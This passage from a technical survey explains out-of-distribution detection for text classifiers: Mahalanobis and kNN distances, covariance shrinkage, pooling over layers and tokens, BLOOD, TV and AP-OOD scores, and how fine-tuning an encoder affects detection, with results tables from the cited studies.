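The first practical problem is having too few examples to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 524,800 distinct entries for embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Suppose the bank has ten examples for each of 77 intents. Once each class mean is subtracted, the 770 examples can vary in at most 693 directions, so at least 331 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero and the matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more examples an inverse exists, but the smallest estimated variances tend to be too small, and dividing by them turns trivial differences into very large distances. Sharing one matrix across all classes already helps, since a separate matrix for each intent would be estimated from only that intent's examples.

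The usual remedy in statistics is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (ordinary distance, up to a constant factor). For the first example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, λ = 0.1 changes the variances to 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of (2, 0) moves from 1 to 1.05 and that of (0, 2) from 16 to 9.1. Shrinkage stabilises the estimate but gives less weight to the directions in which the reference data vary least. Standard statistical software can choose λ from the reference examples, without any OOD data.

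Embedding length is another source of error. If a class's embeddings formed a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian cloud, their lengths should be nearly equal, because a vector's squared length adds up so many separate contributions. Müller and Hein found that in some image classifiers the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes. In one of these models, images with longer embeddings got higher OOD scores, whether or not they were ID. Single-colour images, such as plain black ones, tend to produce short embeddings, so detectors often classified them as ID.

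Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. Across the 44 classifiers, it lowered the average share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution from 42.5% to 34.9%. Results got worse on three classifiers, two of which had embeddings whose lengths already behaved as the Gaussian model predicts. None of the 44 was a text model. For text, a developer can plot the embedding lengths of the reference examples against their Mahalanobis scores. If the two rise together, the division is worth trying.

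Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class is normally distributed, which may not be true. Sun and colleagues tested their image embeddings for normality, and every class failed. The detector can still work in such cases, and Lee and colleagues got strong results with the same assumption. The harm is greatest when a class has several centres. If the bank's "transfer" intent contains both two-word commands and long stories about missing payments, its mean may lie between the two groups, and an unrelated message that falls there would look more typical than messages from either group. kNN avoids this problem, and a developer who prefers Mahalanobis can split the class in two.

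### Mahalanobis distance on intent datasets

Podolskiy and colleagues ran the fullest early test of these scores on transformer encoders for text. They fine-tuned base, large and distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa to recognise intents (a distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one). They compared these with a word-count classifier, and with a convolutional network and an LSTM that used GloVe word vectors. They scored the neural classifiers by MSP, and computed the Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from the convolutional network and the transformers. The competing method, from earlier dialogue research, was a likelihood ratio. It trains one language model on the ID requests and another on noisy copies of them, then flags requests whose likelihood under the first model is not much higher than under the second.

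CLINC150 supplied 15,000 training requests and 1,000 OOD test requests. ROSTD supplied 30,000 training requests in 12 intents, and 3,000 OOD test utterances that are mostly subjective, vague or over-emotional. The researchers also ran ROSTD with its 12 intents merged into three. On SNIPS they held out a quarter of the data, by intent, as OOD. Each AUROC below is an average of ten runs:

| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD, 12 intents | ROSTD, 3 classes | SNIPS |
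|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MSP | 0.915 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.924 |
| LSTM, MSP | 0.909 | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| Convolutional network, MSP | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.937 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.871 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.835 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.953 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

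RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance performed best on every dataset. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of RoBERTa with MSP because both were close to the maximum, but the difference matters at a practical cutoff. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of OOD requests, MSP wrongly flagged 11.6% of valid CLINC150 requests, compared with 6.8% for Mahalanobis distance. On SNIPS the figures were 25.5% and 12.3%, but they varied by 22 and 10 points from run to run, so that gap is much less certain.

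Much of the advantage over the older systems comes from the encoder, since RoBERTa with MSP beat all of them. The Mahalanobis distance also depends on good embeddings. Switching the convolutional network from MSP to Mahalanobis helped on CLINC150 and ROSTD but hurt on SNIPS. Larger encoders did better, mainly on CLINC150. Distillation weakened MSP but left the Mahalanobis score almost unchanged, which is useful for assistants that run on phones.

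### Why the distance fits fine-tuned encoders

Podolskiy and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the embeddings. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the cosine similarity between two class means averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the means were nearly perpendicular. Their lengths differed by about 1%, and individual requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the mean of their class. The convolutional network's class means were less distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35 to one another.

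If every request lies close to one of 150 class means, the reference embeddings occupy roughly 150 of the several hundred available dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance can be rewritten to show what follows from this. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the reference data vary along each, with variances λ_1, λ_2 and so on. The squared distance is then a sum over all d directions:

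(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

where y_i is the component of f(x) − μ_c along direction i. Beyond the directions that ID requests use, λ_i is tiny. A component of 0.5 adds only 0.06 to the sum where the variance is 4, but 25 where the variance is 0.01. An OOD request that strays even slightly into the unused directions therefore gets a high score.

Podolskiy and colleagues plotted these terms for each CLINC150 test request, using a single mean for all classes. OOD requests stood out from about the 150th direction onwards. In the same plot, the two groups were barely separated for RoBERTa before fine-tuning and only weakly separated for the convolutional network. Euclidean distance, which doesn't divide by the variance in each direction, did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance. The one-mean version did almost as well as the class-based one, and its performance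 dropped less when the researchers cut the training data, which suggests that class membership isn't the most important factor.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) found a similar dependence on the encoder for images in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used 100 kinds of object as ID and ten other kinds as near-OOD. A fine-tuned vision transformer reached an AUROC of 0.955 with Mahalanobis and 0.919 with MSP. For a fine-tuned convolutional network, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.817 and 0.812.

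Podolskiy and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry also has a weakness. An encoder that overfits its intent classes may lose the structure the distance relies on. Even a well-trained encoder places requests by their wording and topic, so an unsupported request that closely resembles a supported one lands inside a known cluster. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message but none for reading one, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as a supported request.

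## Choosing which layers and tokens to read

Every distance score starts from one embedding per input, but a transformer produces a hidden state for every token at every layer. A developer can use one hidden state, average several into one vector, or compute scores from many of them and combine the scores. The model computes all the hidden states in a single pass, so reading more of them adds little computation.

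### Averaging over tokens and layers

In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, a special marker comes before the first word, and the classifier reads that marker's hidden state at the last layer. The usual Mahalanobis detector for text reads the same vector. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that fine-tuning optimises this vector for classification, which may not suit OOD detection. For instance, if sentence length does not help to separate the bank's intents, the vector can lose that information, even though an unusually long message may be a sign of OOD input.

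Their alternative, Avg-Avg, averages the hidden states of all tokens in each layer and then averages the layers:

P(x) = (1/L) Σ_l [ (1/n) Σ_t h_l,t ]

L is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens, and h_l,t is the hidden state of token t at layer l. The Mahalanobis detector uses P(x) in place of the marker's vector. P(x) has the same length as a single hidden state, so the detector needs no extra storage.

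Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on two sentiment datasets, a set of questions sorted by type, and 20 Newsgroups. The OOD inputs came from other tasks. They changed only the embedding, and averaged the results over the four reference sets:

| Embedding | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are |
|---|---|---|
| First token, last layer | 0.967 | 17.4% |
| All tokens, last layer | 0.970 | 14.8% |
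| First token, all layers | 0.974 | 13.3% |
| All tokens, all layers | 0.993 | 3.1% |

Either average alone helps slightly, and the two together help much more. Avg-Avg also raised the mean AUROC on the four other encoders that Chen and colleagues tried, by between 0.01 (BERT-base) and 0.05 (ALBERT-base). They have no theory of why it works, but they trained simple classifiers to recover properties of a sentence from its embedding. These classifiers identified the sentence's length category 49% of the time from the first token at the last layer and 91% of the time from the Avg-Avg embedding. Accuracy on the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure rose from 26% to 41%.

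The extra information helps most when the style of the text has changed. With SST-2 movie-review sentences as ID and IMDB reviews as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976, though part of that gain may reflect length, since the IMDB reviews are much longer. When the OOD inputs were news topics held out from the same collection, the AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.838, and on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests it rose from 0.976 to 0.979. Avg-Avg should therefore help a bank notice that it is receiving a different kind of text, but it will barely help the bank detect unsupported requests written in the usual style.

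Choosing a subset of layers adds little over averaging all of them. Chen and colleagues searched for the best combination using the test data, which no developer could do in practice. The best combination used seven layers and scored only 0.3 points higher (on a 100-point scale) than the average of all twelve.

The first token is a poor choice for generative models because its hidden state doesn't depend on any later token. If every input starts with the same marker, this hidden state is the same for every input. An average over all tokens includes early ones, whose hidden states contain little information about the text, but it is less sensitive to how the input ends than the last token's hidden state is.

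### Combining scores from every layer

Averaging layers into one vector can dilute a signal that is strong at only a few of them. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, took a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 and computed three different scores at each of its twelve layers. The AUROC varied widely between layers, the pattern changed with the OOD dataset, and the last layer was rarely the best. A developer with labelled examples of both ID and OOD text could pick a layer and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its hidden states. Darrin and colleagues wanted a method that needs no OOD text, so they score the input at every layer and treat the list of scores as a new kind of data:

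1. For each reference example, compute an OOD score at each of the L layers. With a class-based score such as Mahalanobis distance, do this for each class.
2. For each class, fit an anomaly detector to the lists of L scores that its reference examples produced.
3. For a new input, compute its own list for each class and measure how unusual the list is.
4. Take the smallest result over the classes as the final OOD score.

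Averaging the L scores would lose information, because layers differ in scale. Suppose a model has three layers, and ID requests typically score 1, 2 and 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at the first layer and 3 at the third. A request that scores 2, 2 and 10 raises the average by only 0.33, which the third layer's ordinary variation would hide. But its first score is ten standard deviations above the typical value, which an anomaly detector fitted to the reference lists can pick up.

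Two of the anomaly detectors that Darrin and colleagues tried performed best, each in a different way. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point stands alone, and unusual points need fewer splits. Integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth draws random directions, finds the share of reference points on either side of the new point along each one, and averages the smaller share across directions. The depth is near one half for a point in the middle of the reference data and near zero for a point outside it. Darrin and colleagues also used IRW depth, with the sign reversed, to score the hidden states directly.

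They tested these combinations on a benchmark they built, MILTOOD-C. It has 27 classification datasets in English, French, Spanish and German, with between 2 and 150 classes. Each test pairs a classifier's own dataset with a different dataset in the same language. (Their paper puts the number of pairs at 180 in one place and over 186 in another, and the number of models at six and at four.) These are mean AUROCs over all pairs and models:

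| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean over layers | Isolation forest | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| IRW depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Maximum softmax probability and energy both reached 0.83. When set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, the best combination, cosine similarity followed by IRW depth, flagged 2% of ID inputs, compared with 22% for last-layer cosine similarity. On average, the combination beat a hypothetical detector that always used the best single layer for each test.

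Darrin and colleagues conclude that fitting an anomaly detector to the layer scores consistently helps, but with Mahalanobis distance, four of their five anomaly detectors did worse than the last layer alone. The 0.99 is the best result from 15 combinations, chosen on the same benchmark, so it may not hold on new data. The isolation forest improved all three scores and is a safer choice, although its gain over the last layer is only 0.02 for cosine and Mahalanobis. The OOD inputs came from other datasets, so the benchmark does not directly test unsupported requests like those in Banking77, where the in-distribution and OOD inputs come from one source.

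With cosine similarity, developers need to leave each reference example out of its own comparison. Otherwise, its closest match is itself, and it gets the same perfect score at every layer. Darrin and colleagues define the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class and layer, so a dataset with few examples per class, such as CLINC150, needs shrinkage or a shared matrix.

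### Measuring how hidden states change between layers

A detector can also use how the model transforms a text from one layer to the next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) introduces BLOOD, a detector of this kind that needs the model's weights but no reference examples. It would suit a developer who downloads a fine-tuned classifier whose publisher never released the training data.

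BLOOD measures how much a layer's output would change if its input changed very slightly. If h_l is the hidden state at layer l and f_(l+1) is the function that the next layer applies, the score for that step is

φ_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j ( ∂(f_(l+1))_i / ∂(h_l)_j )²

Each term is the squared rate at which output i changes with input j. If a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the four rates are 1, 2, 0 and 1, then φ = 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. Rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give φ = 0.75, which indicates a smoother transformation. Jelenić and colleagues expected fine-tuning to smooth the transformations around ID text and leave those around other text roughly as sharp as before, so a high φ marks an input as unfamiliar.

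Computing every rate would take one evaluation of the layer for each number in the hidden state. BLOOD instead estimates the sum of the squared rates. It draws two random vectors, v and w, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and computes (wᵀJv)², where J is the matrix of rates. The average over many draws approaches the sum because the products of different rates cancel. Jelenić and colleagues used 50 draws and followed only the first token's hidden state.

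The tests of BLOOD used the encoders RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each fine-tuned on eight datasets, with sentences from a large general corpus as OOD inputs. The score from the final step between layers usually beat the average over all steps. It was significantly better than MSP in 9 of the 16 tests, with the largest gain on patent texts with RoBERTa (an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.702). But Mahalanobis distance beat it in 15 of the 16, so BLOOD is mainly an option for developers who have no reference examples.

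BLOOD's performance also depends on how hard the classification task is. When Jelenić and colleagues cut the patent dataset to two classes, ELECTRA's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.717 with BLOOD and rose from 0.786 to 0.932 with MSP. They suggest that fine-tuning sharpens the model's transformations of OOD text only when the task is hard enough to force larger changes to the model.

BLOOD also does poorly at detecting inputs from classes the model was not trained on. With half of the newsgroup topics as ID and the other half as OOD, BLOOD had an AUROC of 0.616 on RoBERTa, against 0.695 for MSP. Gulati and colleagues found the same weakness in an independent test on a fine-tuned sentence encoder. With half of the Banking77 intents as ID, the AUROC was 0.701 for BLOOD, 0.883 for MSP and 0.926 for Mahalanobis distance. On CLINC150 it was 0.871, 0.964 and 0.978. BLOOD ranked last among all the methods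 in each of their seven settings.

The trajectory volatility (TV) score measures change between layers relative to reference examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* for generative models that answer maths problems, where ordinary embeddings work poorly. The answers are short strings of digits and symbols, so very different problems can have the same one, as when 1 + 3 and the integral of *x* from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Question embeddings are not much better. In one example, the embedding of "2+3+4=?" was closer to that of an algebra expression with exponents (cosine similarity 0.83) than to that of "8-0+9=?" (0.65).

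Wang and colleagues average the hidden states of the output tokens at each layer, giving a vector y_l, and estimate a mean μ_l and covariance Σ_l for each layer from the reference examples. They then take the average change in Mahalanobis distance from layer to layer:

f(y_l) = (y_l − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (y_l − μ_l)

TV(x) = (1/L) Σ_l | f(y_l) − f(y_(l−1)) |

If an input's distances at four successive layers are 3, 4, 4 and 5, the absolute changes are 1, 0 and 1, and their average, the TV score, is 0.67. Distances of 3, 9, 2 and 8 give a score of 6.33. An input with a constant distance of 50 gets a score of 0, so the TV score can miss text that is equally far from the reference examples at every layer.

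Wang and colleagues based the score on an observation about Llama2-7B, a generative model with 32 layers, which they had fine-tuned on simple arithmetic word problems. Up to about the 20th layer, hidden states changed little from layer to layer for any problem. The changes then grew, but they soon shrank again for ID problems and stayed large for OOD problems. The researchers interpreted the shrinking changes as a sign that the model had largely finished working out the ID problems by that point. They also offer a theorem that two samples' scores are more likely to differ when the answers are alike, but this doesn't show that OOD samples score higher. The theorem also assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent, although each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output.

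The experimental results are strong. The far-OOD problems came from five areas of advanced mathematics, such as geometry and precalculus, and the near-OOD problems came from five other collections of word problems and simple equations:

| Score | Llama2-7B, far-OOD | Llama2-7B, near-OOD | GPT2-XL, far-OOD | GPT2-XL, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.787 | 0.601 | 0.705 | 0.671 |
| Perplexity (how surprising the model finds its output) | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
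| Mahalanobis, input embedding | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis, output embedding | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

The ID collection has only 600 problems, 360 for fine-tuning and 240 for testing. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of OOD problems to make the results more stable, but this added no ID problems. Each of Llama2-7B's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so 360 examples cannot give an invertible covariance matrix without a correction such as shrinkage. Text length can also affect the score, since an average over a few tokens fluctuates more than one over many. Wang and colleagues report a similar advantage on multiple-choice questions. These results are promising for tasks with short, uniform answers, but they don't show that TV would beat simpler scores on customer messages.

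### Pooling tokens without averaging them

Averaging over tokens can hide what is unfamiliar about a text. Hofmann and colleagues show this with sequences of two tokens, each a point in the plane. Every ID sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the sequences average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them, even though their individual tokens lie in different places.

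AP-OOD, their detector, replaces the plain average inside the Mahalanobis distance. The first step is to write the distance as a sum over directions:

(z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ) = Σ_j (w_jᵀz̄ − w_jᵀμ)²

Here z̄ is the average of the input's token vectors, μ is the reference mean, and the vectors w_j satisfy Σ⁻¹ = Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ. Each w_j can be a principal direction of the reference data divided by the standard deviation along it. With variances of 4 and 0.25 along the two axes, this gives w_1 = (0.5, 0) and w_2 = (0, 2). If the mean is at the origin, the point (0, 2) scores 0² + 4² = 16, the same as with the usual formula.

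In the second step, each direction computes its own weighted average of the tokens. If Z is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, the average for direction j is

z̄_j = Z · softmax(β Zᵀw_j)

This is attention pooling. The weight of each token grows with its dot product with w_j, and β controls how sharply. AP-OOD pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way to get a separate μ_j for each direction, and the distance becomes

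d²(x) = Σ_j (w_jᵀz̄_j − w_jᵀμ_j)²

When β = 0, every token has equal weight, and if the number of directions equals the embedding dimension, the formula reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-token example with a single direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the dot products for an ID sequence are 2 and −2. The softmax weights are therefore 0.982 and 0.018, and the pooled value is 2 × 0.982 − 2 × 0.018 = 1.93. The reference set gives the same value, so d² is about 0 for the ID sequence. Both tokens of an OOD sequence have a dot product of 0 with w, so the pooled value is 0 and d² = 1.93² = 3.7.

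AP-OOD learns the directions from the N reference sequences by minimising

(1/N) Σ_i d²(x_i) − Σ_j log ‖w_j‖²

The first term makes the distances of reference sequences small. The logarithm keeps it from shrinking every w_j to zero, which would give every input a distance of zero. In one dimension with β = 0, the loss is w²σ² − log w², where σ² is the variance of the averages. It is smallest at w² = 1/σ², the weight that the Mahalanobis distance uses. The loss fits each direction separately and has no term that keeps them apart, so any differences among them must come from their starting values. Hofmann and colleagues also describe a larger version in which each direction is a set of several vectors that share one softmax over all the tokens. The language model stays frozen, and training takes 1,000 steps on 100,000 reference sequences.

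The main test of AP-OOD uses PEGASUS, a summarising model fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles. The OOD inputs are articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, articles from 38 other news publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. With scores on the input embeddings, and the cutoff set to accept 95% of ID inputs, AP-OOD accepted 4.67% of OOD inputs on average. The next best method was Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map reference embeddings into a tight sphere. It accepted 27.84%. Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens accepted 39.69% and kNN 60.56%. The gap was largest on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which are closest in kind to the reference set. AP-OOD accepted 12.9% of them, Deep SVDD 74.2% and Mahalanobis distance 92.2%.

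These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, Hofmann and colleagues report 5.91% for AP-OOD and 27.77% for the next best method, so the advantage is about the same size in both versions.

Pooling helped much less with translation. For a transformer trained to translate English into French, the preprint reports that AP-OOD accepted 75.25% of OOD inputs with input embeddings (kNN accepted 80.27%) and 70.37% with output embeddings (perplexity accepted 77.08%). The conference abstract gives 68.13% and 75.19% for the better of these two comparisons. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between test sets. With input embeddings, AP-OOD accepted 22% of texts about information technology but 95% of a news test set. The news set comes from the same translation competition as the training data, so its texts may be hard to detect partly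 because they are barely OOD.

AP-OOD takes longer to compute than the Mahalanobis distance, but much less time than the encoder takes to process the text. Hofmann and colleagues compared it with other scores on token embeddings, but not with averaging over layers, so it is unclear how much, if at all, it would outperform Avg-Avg. They also tried it on Pythia-160M, a small generative model without a separate encoder, and left large language models to future work. One obstacle they name is that such models are trained in several phases on different data, which makes it unclear what should count as ID.

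## Deciding whether to fine-tune the encoder

A detector can use embeddings from the original pretrained encoder or from one fine-tuned on the in-distribution task. The bank needs a fine-tuned encoder to sort messages by intent, but its detector can use a different one. A frozen copy of the original model can run beside the classifier and supply embeddings for a distance score. This requires a second pass through a model of the same size. It also rules out MSP and energy, because a frozen encoder has no trained output layer.

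### What fine-tuning does to the embeddings

Fine-tuning usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This pushes the classes apart. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured the effect on RoBERTa-base with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set. Before fine-tuning, the mean embeddings of two topics were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while messages lay about 4 degrees from their own topic's mean, so all twenty topics formed one cluster. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), the topic means were 92 degrees apart.

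The same training can discard information that does not help separate the classes. Using image classifiers trained on a single domain, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that almost all the variation ends up in at most C − 1 directions for C classes, which would be a single direction for a two-class sentiment model. Variation in the other directions shrinks for ID and OOD inputs alike, so a distance score has little left to measure. The collapse need not be complete. In the RoBERTa model that Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned on 150 intents, OOD requests still stood out in the directions that ID requests barely used.

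Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence for text that fine-tuning can harm detection, in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, a later paper from the group behind Avg-Avg. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and, as training went on, tested how well simple classifiers could tell from the embeddings how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on sentiment rose while accuracy on both of these tests fell, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell with them. Length alone separates the two datasets almost perfectly, since IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so detection suffers when the embeddings carry less information about length.

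If fine-tuning removes the features that distinguish unfamiliar text, the encoder can place that text among the familiar classes. Jelenić and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2, used Yelp reviews as the OOD data, and found that some standard detectors did worse than chance. They suspect that Yelp reviews, which are longer, contain more signs of sentiment, which would make the classifier more confident about them than about SST-2 test sentences.

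### Text from another domain

Uppaal and colleagues compared frozen RoBERTa-base with three ways of fine-tuning it for ten epochs. The first used only cross-entropy. The second, task-adaptive pretraining, continued masked-word training on the ID text for three epochs before fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The third added a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together embeddings of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. They scored inputs by Mahalanobis and kNN distance, computed from the first token's hidden state.

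Eight of their tests pair two different datasets, and a ninth splits one collection of news headlines, NewsCategory, into ID and OOD topics. The figures below are for Mahalanobis distance. Like every error rate in this section, they give the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs:

| ID → OOD | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Continued pretraining | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
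| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 0.0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups → image captions | 0.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups → NewsCategory | 0.0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0.0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
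| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| NewsCategory, held-out topics | 93.9% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% |

The frozen encoder outperforms the fine-tuned one on all eight tests between datasets. It makes no errors at this cutoff on six of them, and neither does kNN distance. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to each domain forming a single cluster in the pretrained space, so OOD text from another domain lies in its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster by class, and the OOD text tends to end up in the gaps between the classes it most resembles.

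However, seven of the eight tests use 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, and its long posts, with subject lines and signatures, are unlike any other text in the comparison. Chen and colleagues got similarly perfect results with a frozen encoder on 20 Newsgroups. But with SST-2 as ID and text from other tasks as OOD, Mahalanobis distance accepted 35.8% of the OOD inputs using the frozen encoder and 48.8% using the fine-tuned one. The frozen encoder still did better, but by much less than the 20 Newsgroups results suggest.

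### Unsupported classes in the same domain

The last row of the table reverses the conclusion. When ID and OOD headlines come from the same news site and differ only in topic, frozen Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Frozen kNN has an AUROC of 0.82 but still accepts 84.5% of the OOD headlines. The pretrained encoder places all the headlines in one cluster, so the held-out topics overlap with the known ones, and only training on the labels separates them.

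Continued fine-tuning makes Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting OOD text from another dataset but better at detecting held-out topics from the same dataset. With newsgroup messages as ID and RTE as OOD, training the cross-entropy classifier for ten epochs instead of one raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 85.8%, but also raised the share of OOD text accepted from 22.1% to 28.5%. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, accuracy barely changed (93.8% to 93.9%), while the share accepted rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. On the held-out news topics, the share accepted fell from 62.6% to 47.9% over the same ten epochs.

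Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early. Their figures support this for text from another domain. After four epochs, the newsgroup classifier had already reached 85.1% accuracy and wrongly accepted 23.8% of the RTE text. But most of the harm comes in the first epoch, when this error rises from 0% to 22.1%, so stopping early still leaves detection worse than with a frozen encoder. For unsupported topics, whether to stop early depends on the score. Mahalanobis distance needed the extra epochs, while kNN was about as good after one epoch (48.1%) as after ten (48.9%).

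Linear probing, which trains only the output layer and leaves the encoder frozen, is another apparent compromise. On 20 Newsgroups it reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten. A bank that used it could still detect out-of-domain text well, but its intent classifier would not be accurate enough to use.

### Fine-tuning with a contrastive loss

A developer can change the fine-tuning objective instead of choosing how long to fine-tune. Zhou and colleagues add a contrastive term to the cross-entropy loss and train only on ID data, using messages from other known intents in place of OOD messages.

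They tried two versions. The supervised contrastive loss scales each embedding to length 1, giving z_i, and for every same-class pair (i, p) in a batch adds a term proportional to

−log [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

where a runs over all the other messages in the batch and τ is a temperature, set to 0.3. This is a softmax over similarities, so once a same-class message is clearly more similar than the rest, the loss is almost flat and the classes stop moving apart.

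Their own version replaces the softmax with a margin. If h_i is the unscaled embedding, P(i) the other messages of the same class in the batch, and N(i) the messages of different classes, then

L_pos = Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ‖h_i − h_p‖²

L_neg = Σ_i (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{n∈N(i)} max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

L_margin = (L_pos + L_neg) / (dM)

Here d is the embedding dimension and M is the batch size. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two messages of the same class in the batch, so it needs no tuning on OOD data. Suppose two lost-card messages lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two transfer messages lie at 1.5 and 2.5. The margin is 1² = 1. The messages at 1 and 1.5 belong to different classes, but their squared distance is only 0.25, so the loss pushes them apart. The other pairs from different classes are beyond the margin and add nothing to the loss. The loss still pulls each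 same-class pair together.

Mahalanobis distance benefits particularly from tight classes because it divides by the variance within classes. In tests on RoBERTa-large with four reference datasets and OOD text from other tasks, the margin loss cut the average share of OOD inputs accepted by Mahalanobis distance from 7.3% to 1.7%, while the supervised contrastive loss raised it to 10.5%. With MSP, the margin loss barely changed the share, from 35.0% to 33.7%. It did not reduce classifier accuracy.

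The margin loss helped less when other researchers tested it and when the tests were harder. In Uppaal and colleagues' seven newsgroup tests, it averaged 15.5% with Mahalanobis distance, against 19.2% for cross-entropy, and did worse than cross-entropy on three. When Zhou and colleagues held out one newsgroup topic as OOD, the margin loss raised AUROC only from 0.772 to 0.785.

Batch size matters too, because either loss can pull two messages of the same class together only if both are in the same batch. With 77 equally common intents, a randomly drawn batch of 32 contains about six such pairs on average. Uppaal and colleagues used batches of four with 20 topics, which gives about one pair every three batches. This may be why their contrastive training performed so much like cross-entropy.

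### Combining a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on a more balanced set of benchmarks than Uppaal and colleagues did. Four have background shift, with the same labels but a different source: SST-2 against IMDB, and toxic tweets against toxic Wikipedia comments, each in both directions. The other four hold out classes or use annotated unknown intents, from two news datasets, ROSTD and CLINC150. All but the last row use a single RoBERTa-base encoder:

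| Score | Background shift | Unsupported classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| kNN, frozen | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| GNOME (both encoders) | 36.9% | 36.1% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. On the movie reviews, frozen Mahalanobis distance accepted at most 1.5% of OOD inputs. On the toxic comments, it accepted 44% in one direction and 74% in the other, so a frozen encoder does not solve background shift in general. On CLINC150, it accepted 73% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 12% after fine-tuning.

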